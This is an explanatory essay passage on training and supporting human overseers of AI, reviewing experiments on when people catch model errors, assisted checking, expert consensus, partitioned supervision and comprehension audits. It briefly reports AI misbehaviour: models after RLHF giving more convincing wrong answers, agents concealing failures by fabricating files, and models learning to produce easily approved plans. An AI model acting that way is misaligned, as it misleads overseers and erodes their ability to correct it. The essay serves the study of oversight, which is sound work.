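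Other researchers trained models to write critiques. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues described in 2024, pointed out bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People reviewed code better with CriticGPT than without it. With its help, they caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer false ones.

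In the same year, Wen and colleagues found that a model's mistakes can become harder to catch after reinforcement learning from human feedback, an ordinary training method that rewards a model for answers people approve of. Their models became no better at answering questions about long texts or writing programs, but the models' answers became more convincing, even though nobody had asked them to mislead. When people had 3 to 10 minutes per answer, the rate at which they approved incorrect answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. An overseer's job can therefore get harder even when the model does not become more capable.

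### How often people are right when the model is wrong

The largest experiment of this kind compares people and models on tasks that resemble oversight. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. People judged whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse it, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, and whether an AI agent was behaving suspiciously. They also answered questions about facts, cultures, reasoning and bias. Three people answered each item, and the most common answer counted as the human one. The main comparison was with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model.

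The analysis uses three quantities:

opportunity = share of all items on which the human is right and the model is wrong

risk = share of all items on which the human is wrong and the model is right

correction rate = opportunity / share of all items on which the model is wrong

Working without help, people were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5% (the risk). Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore have been right on 78.0% of items (65.3 + 12.7). Of the 34.7% of items that Sonnet got wrong, people got 36.7% right (the correction rate).

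A correction rate is hard to interpret without the risk, because a person who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will correct about half of the model's errors.

People also gave better second opinions than another model did. On held-out test items, the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.60, while the errors of people and models had a correlation of about 0.41. Gemini was slightly more accurate than the people, but the people corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

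Some of the differences between people's judgments and Sonnet's followed a pattern. On one group of household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people accepted. In reports about insider trading, people cleared 31 honest messages that Sonnet called deceptive, but missed four deceptive ones that it caught. An overseer who knew these tendencies would know when to insist on a refusal and when to reconsider it.

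It is less clear that anyone can turn this opportunity into better decisions. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, pairings and confidence measures for choosing between the human's answer and the model's. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points lower than always relying on whichever of the two was more accurate.

The similar overall scores do not show that people are keeping up with AI in general, because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which their screening model scored below 70%. They reviewed more than 40 candidate benchmarks and most often rejected one because models already did too well on it. For example, the screening model scored 95.8% on a test of finding hidden flaws in programs. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were also not the strongest models available in 2026.

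### Better answers from weaker checkers

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of AI assistance. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each. The researchers showed the answers in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence in them, hoping people would notice when its top answer was wrong. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

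| People's working conditions | Accuracy | Correction rate | Model errors corrected per 1,000 items | Right model answers replaced with wrong ones per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 127 | 155 |
| With Sonnet's suggested answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 71 | 107 |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 132 | 142 |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% | 80 | 69 |

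The last two columns for the assisted groups are calculated from the published percentages. With Gemini's help, people corrected about 52 fewer errors per 1,000 items but also spoiled about 73 fewer right answers, so their accuracy rose by two points. An employer who measured only accuracy would conclude that the overseers had improved, even though they had become a weaker independent check on Gemini. Someone who always knew whether to believe Gemini or the overseer could have reached 76.6% accuracy when the overseers worked without help, but only about 71.4% when they had it.

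Higher accuracy does not make up for fewer corrections if the overseer's job is to stop a few dangerous actions. When detailed plans for the household robot were unsafe, people working alone gave the right answer 89.7% of the time. That fell to 81.2% with suggested answers and 84.9% with smaller questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

The suggested answers did not work as intended. When Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% on items about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Gemini's smaller questions often left people little to do. On the questions about cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers.

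One item shows how a plausible reason can sway people's judgments. A user had asked a chatbot whether music could have bad effects on hormones. The two possible replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether the effects resembled those in a film the user had watched. The user preferred that reply, as did all three people who judged the item without help. Sonnet's comments called the question about the film out of place, and all three people who saw those comments chose the other reply. The item did not include the earlier conversation, which might have explained the mention of a film.

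Assistance may not have caused the fall in the correction rate, because Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. The assistants also couldn't search the web, while the models whose errors people were supposed to correct could do so on two sets of tasks. On one of these, a set of factual questions, people's accuracy fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's suggestions, perhaps because the suggestions were worse than the answers the models gave using search.

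The participants were paid online workers with no specialist training for these tasks. People who know a field well may judge more independently, as the senior radiology residents did when shown misleading cancer estimates. That possibility matters for training, but this experiment did not test it.

Even counting the corrections was difficult. In an early version of the data, one group of unassisted answers was decided by a vote of about seven people per question instead of three, which made working alone look better than it was. On the questions about cultures, the software that read the answers discarded 25.8% of the unassisted ones because of their format, but almost none from people who used Gemini's smaller questions. The researchers fixed both problems, but an employer comparing groups of overseers could easily make the same mistakes without noticing.

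### Evidence without a verdict

The earlier experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests that the form of the help matters. They had people check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individuals working alone. But on the 280 sentences it was least confident about, it was right only about 60% of the time, and people did better.

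On those difficult sentences, nine groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's work and a tenth worked without it. Only showing people the search results and selected quotations, without the reasoning or the verdict, reliably raised accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those without help. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence thus helped people agree with a correct AI without making them worse at correcting a mistaken one.

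People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did significantly worse than unassisted people when the AI was wrong, even though every assisted group had read warnings that the information could be misleading. In a follow-up, offering people double pay for getting at least 80% right did not reduce overreliance either. Another group saw two sets of arguments for opposite verdicts, like a one-round debate. This avoided overreliance but did not improve accuracy, possibly because people ignored such a long text.

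The best system used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise took a vote among people who had seen the evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time, more often than the AI alone. This is a real gain on a realistic task, though the researchers chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the result.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to extend this approach to 1,886 items from nine sources, including graduate-level science and deception detection, using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. This time the opportunity was only 8.9%, and combining people with the model raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably.

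On items where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the model got right and by 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Unlike the assistance in the later experiment, which seemed to make people worse at correcting the model, this help did not clearly do so, but most of its benefit came from people agreeing with the model.

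Splitting tasks into smaller questions failed completely on deception. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model might produce questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues later changed the method so that the model had to state the overall purpose and explain how each smaller question served it. This keeps the overseer's attention on the right question, but the overseer can still simply accept the model's answer.

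### Practice and changing help

None of these experiments compared trained raters with a similar untrained group. The closest comparison is a later round of the fact-checking experiment, which used the same pool of people after many had practised. In that round, people working alone judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 difficult sentences, accuracy rose from 67.3% in the second round to 74.1%.

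That would be a large benefit from practice alone, but people who were bad at the task or disliked it may have dropped out. Some participants had also worked on other teams' fact-checking projects. Without a comparison group, Jain and colleagues could not tell how much anyone had learned.

The AI's evidence no longer improved the more skilled group's accuracy, and seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0% on the difficult sentences. Help that suits beginners may therefore make more experienced people less accurate. After training overseers, an employer would need to retest their tools, even if the model has not changed.

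### Experts who agree and are wrong

All of this depends on having the right answers. Where they are hard to get, trainers may use expert consensus instead, but a small study of website design shows that this can work badly.

Companies often test two versions of a web page by showing each to randomly chosen visitors and seeing which leads to more sales or sign-ups. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience with such tests to predict the winners of 50 of them from screenshots. All 50 tests had a statistically significant result, and the old page had won half of them.

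The practitioners agreed with one another quite strongly. The study measured this with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The average kappa between practitioners was 0.53, which means they gave the same answer about three-quarters of the time if they chose each page equally often. But they picked the real winner only 48.5% of the time. Their most confident predictions were right 49.3% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests.

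The vote did not help because the practitioners made the same mistakes. Dooskin estimates that their 15 opinions contained about as much information as two independent ones. AI models behaved similarly in a larger set of tests, where two Gemini models agreed with each other much more (a kappa of 0.74) than with the real results (about 0.2). Dooskin suggests that experts and models have absorbed the same conventional wisdom about what makes a good web page.

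If a course had used the practitioners' majority vote as its answer key, a trainee who learned to match it perfectly would have received full marks but judged no better than chance. Replacing the experts with an AI examiner would not necessarily have helped. An overseer who learned these conventions would also struggle to correct a model that had learned the same ones.

Dooskin's company sells AI predictions of website tests, and the paper labels the result exploratory. With 50 tests, the majority vote's true accuracy could be between about 35% and 62%. Website design is also an extreme case, because a screenshot may not contain enough information to predict what thousands of visitors will do.

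Trainers can still use expert consensus, but they should compare it with real outcomes on a sample of cases before they train overseers to match it. Even 50 cases would be enough to distinguish experts who are right 80% of the time from experts who are guessing. Research on oversight needs the same caution. In the fact-checking experiment, the answer counted as correct was the majority view of three specially trained fact-checkers, so the results partly measure how well ordinary people agree with better-trained ones.

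### No trend in correction rates yet

Researchers would need to track the correction rate across successive models to learn whether people are falling behind. None of the three complementarity experiments does this or compares experts with novices on the same output. Rishub Jain led all three, so they are not independent of one another.

Xu and colleagues reported an opportunity of 8.9%, and a few months later Shi and colleagues reported 12.7%. Dividing by the models' error rates gives correction rates of roughly 29% and 37%. The higher second rate does not necessarily mean that people have become better at correcting AI, because the items, models and participants all differed. In the fact-checking experiment, unassisted people corrected 61.5% of the AI's errors on the difficult sentences, largely because there were only two possible answers, accurate or inaccurate, and the AI's confidence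 was low.

The opportunity is also the wrong quantity to track over time, because it cannot exceed the model's error rate. Xu and colleagues left one set of factual questions out of their combined systems because GPT-5-mini already answered 98.3% of them correctly, so people could correct at most 1.7%. If a model improves that much, the opportunity will shrink even if people catch the same share of its errors as before. A falling correction rate on the same tasks would be better evidence that the remaining errors had become harder for people to see.

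Findings about where people do better than AI may not hold from one study to the next. Researchers had used the experiment by Xu and colleagues to draw up rules about which questions to give to people, such as factual questions that a web search could answer and conversations in which an assistant manipulates someone. Shi and colleagues gave these rules to GPT-5.4-mini and had it decide, for each item in their own study, whether to use its answer or the human one. This did about one percentage point worse than always using the model's answer, a difference that could be due to chance. Both the tasks and the model had changed since the earlier experiment, so it is unclear which made the rules fail.

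## Whether overseer training loses its meaning when models surpass experts

As models improve, overseers may find fewer and fewer errors that they are able to correct. A sceptic about training can turn this worry into an argument:

1. To catch an error, an overseer has to be able to judge the content of the work.
2. AI models exceed human experts on a growing share of tasks.
3. Training cannot lift people far above today's experts.
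4. So training overseers to check content will lose its value.

The conclusion applies only to checking content, which is only part of what overseers do. The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that people cannot judge work they could not have produced. Mathematicians who verify proofs they failed to find are a counterexample, so the strength of the argument depends on how common such cases are.

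### When checking is easier than producing

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, wants to build on such cases. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that people would struggle to evaluate an entire code base written by a model, because it could contain many subtle bugs. But if another model points out a possible bug, checking whether it is real is much easier than finding it.

How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the kind of check. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. A bounded check confirms an answer without redoing the work. For example, someone who cannot solve x³ − 2x = 21 can still confirm that x = 3 is a solution by calculating 27 − 6 = 21. An unbounded check has no such shortcut. Deciding whether a population's growth is better described by a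 curve that keeps rising or by one that levels off takes about as much competence as building the model. Osano argues that it often takes more, because catching a plausible error is harder than avoiding one.

Work can be impossible to check even when it is easy to produce. For example, a beginner can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether any given program will. This is less of a problem in practice than in theory, because an overseer can reject a program that is hard to analyse and ask for a simpler one, although this means losing some good work that nobody could check.

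The sceptic can reply that if a check is quick and limited in scope, software can often do it without a trained person. People are then left with open-ended checks, which require the competence they are assumed to lack. But somebody still has to choose the checks. For example, software can confirm that x = 3 solves an equation, but not that the equation was the right one for the problem.

### Specialists who each rule something out

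Several people can also make a judgement together that none of them could make alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the fact that specialists can often rule out an answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease but not know what the illness is.

Their method estimates how often an AI system is right on multiple-choice questions with K options, where each option belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the right answer lies in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the researchers know the right answer, and if not, they can rule out one option.

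A system that answers correctly always avoids the ruled-out option. A system that answers incorrectly has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options, so it hits the ruled-out one with probability 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of these questions on which the system avoided the ruled-out option, then

estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

When questions have four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%, and calculating this doesn't require knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

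But ruling out one option provides less information than identifying the correct one. To get an equally precise estimate, the researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many judgements, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. That is about four times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tried the method on medical abstracts sorted by type of disease. It estimated accuracy at 68.8%, close to the 70.4% estimated from ordinary answers. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, it estimated 10.8%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points, compared with 19.4% from ordinary answers.

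The researchers generated the judgements in these tests from answer keys instead of asking specialists, so every "no" was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. An error of one percentage point in q changes the estimated accuracy by three points with four options and by 15 points with 16.

The formula also measures a system's average accuracy, so a doctor cannot use it to check whether the diagnosis of a particular patient is right. To check that, a hospital could ask a specialist in every field whether the illness belongs to theirs. If all but one ruled out their own field, the remaining one would have to be correct, provided that the list of fields was complete and no specialist was mistaken. Open-ended work, such as drafting a contract, may not divide into options that experts could rule out in this way.

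Partitioned supervision lowers the competence each overseer needs, since a cardiologist only has to be reliable about hearts. It no longer helps once the model is more reliable than the cardiologist even about hearts.

### Where models remain weak

Models exceed experts on a growing share of tasks, but their ability is uneven. Osano argues that no single level describes what AI can do in mathematics, because AI's reliability varies so much from task to task. As the experiments on correction rates showed, people who are less accurate than a model overall can still be right about some items it gets wrong.

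An overseer may also have information that the model lacks. Adam Hart saw the dialysis catheter because he examined the patient. A more capable model would still have missed the catheter if it worked only from records that did not mention it.

This advantage is easier to preserve with some tools than with others. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which concerns policing, notes that a narrow tool produces a score or a classification, and the officer only has to decide whether it makes sense in a wider context. A general-purpose model automates the officer's analysis itself. The paper calls it "incoherent" to expect both the full productivity benefit of automating that analysis and the safety of human judgement over the same work. This argument is persuasive if someone has to check everything, but an officer who checks only the decisions with serious consequences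 could keep some of the productivity and some of the safety.

Unevenness is a shaky foundation for a training course, however, because a model's weak spots can change with every update.

### Who checks the tools?

Training does not seem able to lift people who work alone far above today's experts. Grandmasters learned from AlphaZero but remained far weaker than it. People can do more with tools. For instance, someone with a proof checker can confirm a proof that no mathematician understands.

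But when the tool is another AI model, someone has to check that model. If a third model does the checking, someone has to check the third model too.

People can escape this regress in two ways. They can use a tool simple enough to inspect, such as a proof checker with a small core program, or they can test a complicated tool by planting errors and counting how many it flags. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, treats human oversight as one more stage of verification whose reliability someone has to establish. AI checkers should be held to the same standard.

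Testing reviewers with planted errors is weaker than inspection, because the test covers only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) concludes that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone proves that AI-run controls are adequate. Nobody has proved that human review is adequate either, so it would be fairer to give human and AI reviewers the same planted errors and compare the results.

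### What is still worth teaching

Subject knowledge stands to lose the most value of the four parts of an overseer's competence. Training a radiologist to reread every scan makes less sense once the model reads scans more reliably than the radiologist does. But the radiologist still needs to know how a missed tumour or an unnecessary biopsy affects a patient. That knowledge helps people set the system's goals and decide which errors matter most.

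It is unclear how much practice at the work itself this requires. Osano advises students to "construct before you delegate", meaning they should build the knowledge needed to understand and check a type of work before handing it to AI, and then delegate only what they can verify. Osano leaves open whether people can learn to verify work without first doing a lot of it unaided. If they can, future overseers may need much less training than today's specialists.

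Knowing how to find failures stays useful to overseers longer than knowing one model's failures. An overseer who knows how to collect a model's errors, look for patterns in them and design checks can do the same with the next model.

Training overseers to stay attentive was never very promising, and it becomes less so as errors get rarer. Software can do more of the continuous monitoring while people decide where to look. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends automated checks and restricted permissions, which keep a system's consequential actions within limits that people can assess.

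Employers still have to give overseers time and authority, but overseers can practise deciding when to stop a system. They do not always have to understand its work to decide. An engineer who does not understand the code an agent is writing can still stop it when it starts deleting files outside its assigned folder. A hospital can suspend a diagnostic tool because staff have started missing more of the errors planted to test them.

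Stopping rules like these depend on visible signs of trouble. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files. A more capable system might hide its failures better, so overseers also need records that the system cannot alter.

The sceptic is therefore right about training people to redo a model's work and compare the answers. Such training will become less valuable wherever models far surpass experts and no easier check exists. Training people to set goals, design checks and stop systems should stay useful for longer, although no trial has tested this.

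### Running out of time before ability

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human overseers long before the work becomes too difficult for them to understand.

A study of code changes at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects found that the median regular contributor's output of code grew by 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Throughout that period, another person still reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use. But by June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for those changes, and to 36% for changes with traces of AI use.

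This could mean that reviewers were paying less attention, that the code was cleaner, or that automated reviewers had already pointed out the obvious problems. The study did not measure how many bugs got through.

Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to protect human understanding with comprehension audits. An independent auditor picks an important piece of work and, at short notice, asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. At least one of them has to understand each important aspect, such as the design and how the code behaves. They do not have to explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the industry could. If they fail the audit, the company cannot release anything that depends on the work until they fix the gap.

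Random audits would detect a widespread problem quickly. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one project in 20 would fail, a 99% chance would require 90 audits.

This is a strong defence of trained human control, because the requirement has consequences and people cannot meet it just by attending a course. But nobody has tried it at a leading AI company, and someone who can explain a program may still miss a bug in it. An employer would have to combine the audits with planted errors to measure both skills.

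### Oversight as an excuse for bad systems

Green (2021) objects to human oversight policies for a reason that does not depend on models surpassing experts. After surveying 41 policies on government use of algorithms, Green concluded that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require. An agency can then point to the human overseer instead of showing that the algorithm is fit for use, so the policies can legitimise flawed systems. Green doubts that training can fully solve this problem, partly because judging an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one.

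Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

This is a good objection to treating a training certificate as proof of safety, but a weaker one to training itself, because tests of trained overseers could supply some of the evidence that Green wants agencies to provide. If the overseers failed, the agency would have a reason not to adopt the system.

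Mitchell and colleagues are more hopeful about human oversight, provided that developers and employers design for it. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because extended use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports. Much of the research they cite concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who oversee it, and the studies of endoscopists have conflicting results.

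Training is only one of the six groups of remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose. They also suggest that employers rotate overseers between tasks and require breaks. Employers could also plant errors and require a break or retraining when an overseer misses one. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse in performance evaluations.

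These remedies would help people who are tired or out of practice, but they would do less for people who could not judge the work even when fully alert, which is the sceptic's concern.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the claim that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. Developers often train models on human approval, so if tired overseers approve whatever sounds fluent, the next model may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve. Keeping overseers alert would then improve future models as well as catch errors in the current one. Overseers' alertness matters less to future models as developers replace human ratings with AI ratings, but people also lose a way to correct the models.

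Gaube and colleagues also take the loss of expertise seriously. They call for deliberate investment in training overseers and maintaining their skills over the long term, and for discussion of where that is worth the time and money. No society can afford to preserve every skill that machines take over. The strongest candidates for this investment are fields where errors are dangerous and there is no easy way to check for them.

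Maintaining expertise may take more than individual courses. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professionals develop their judgement partly through contact with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. Someone who gets a confident answer from an AI system may stop asking a colleague who would have disagreed. Banks does not measure how much this weakens oversight, but setting aside time for colleagues to discuss difficult cases would take little effort.

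### When the overseer takes the blame

An overseer can take the blame for a failure that he or she could not have prevented. Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the overseer protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Training could make this worse. After an accident, an employer could cite the overseer's certificate as evidence that he or she should have caught the error, even if the course never covered that type of error or the overseer had only 30 seconds to review the case.

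Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent scapegoating in their proposed audits. Responsibility for understanding the work is shared, a failed audit cannot affect anyone's performance review, and the organisation has to fix the problem. These protections are sensible, but they may not remove the pressure on individuals. If an audit delays an important release, colleagues will probably know who could not answer the questions.

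Testing with planted errors could also protect overseers from blame, because it shows how many errors people miss even when they do the job properly. If a good overseer catches 80 of the 100 errors in a year's work, that overseer will have approved the other 20. An employer who knows this and keeps the system running has accepted those 20 errors and should be held responsible for them.
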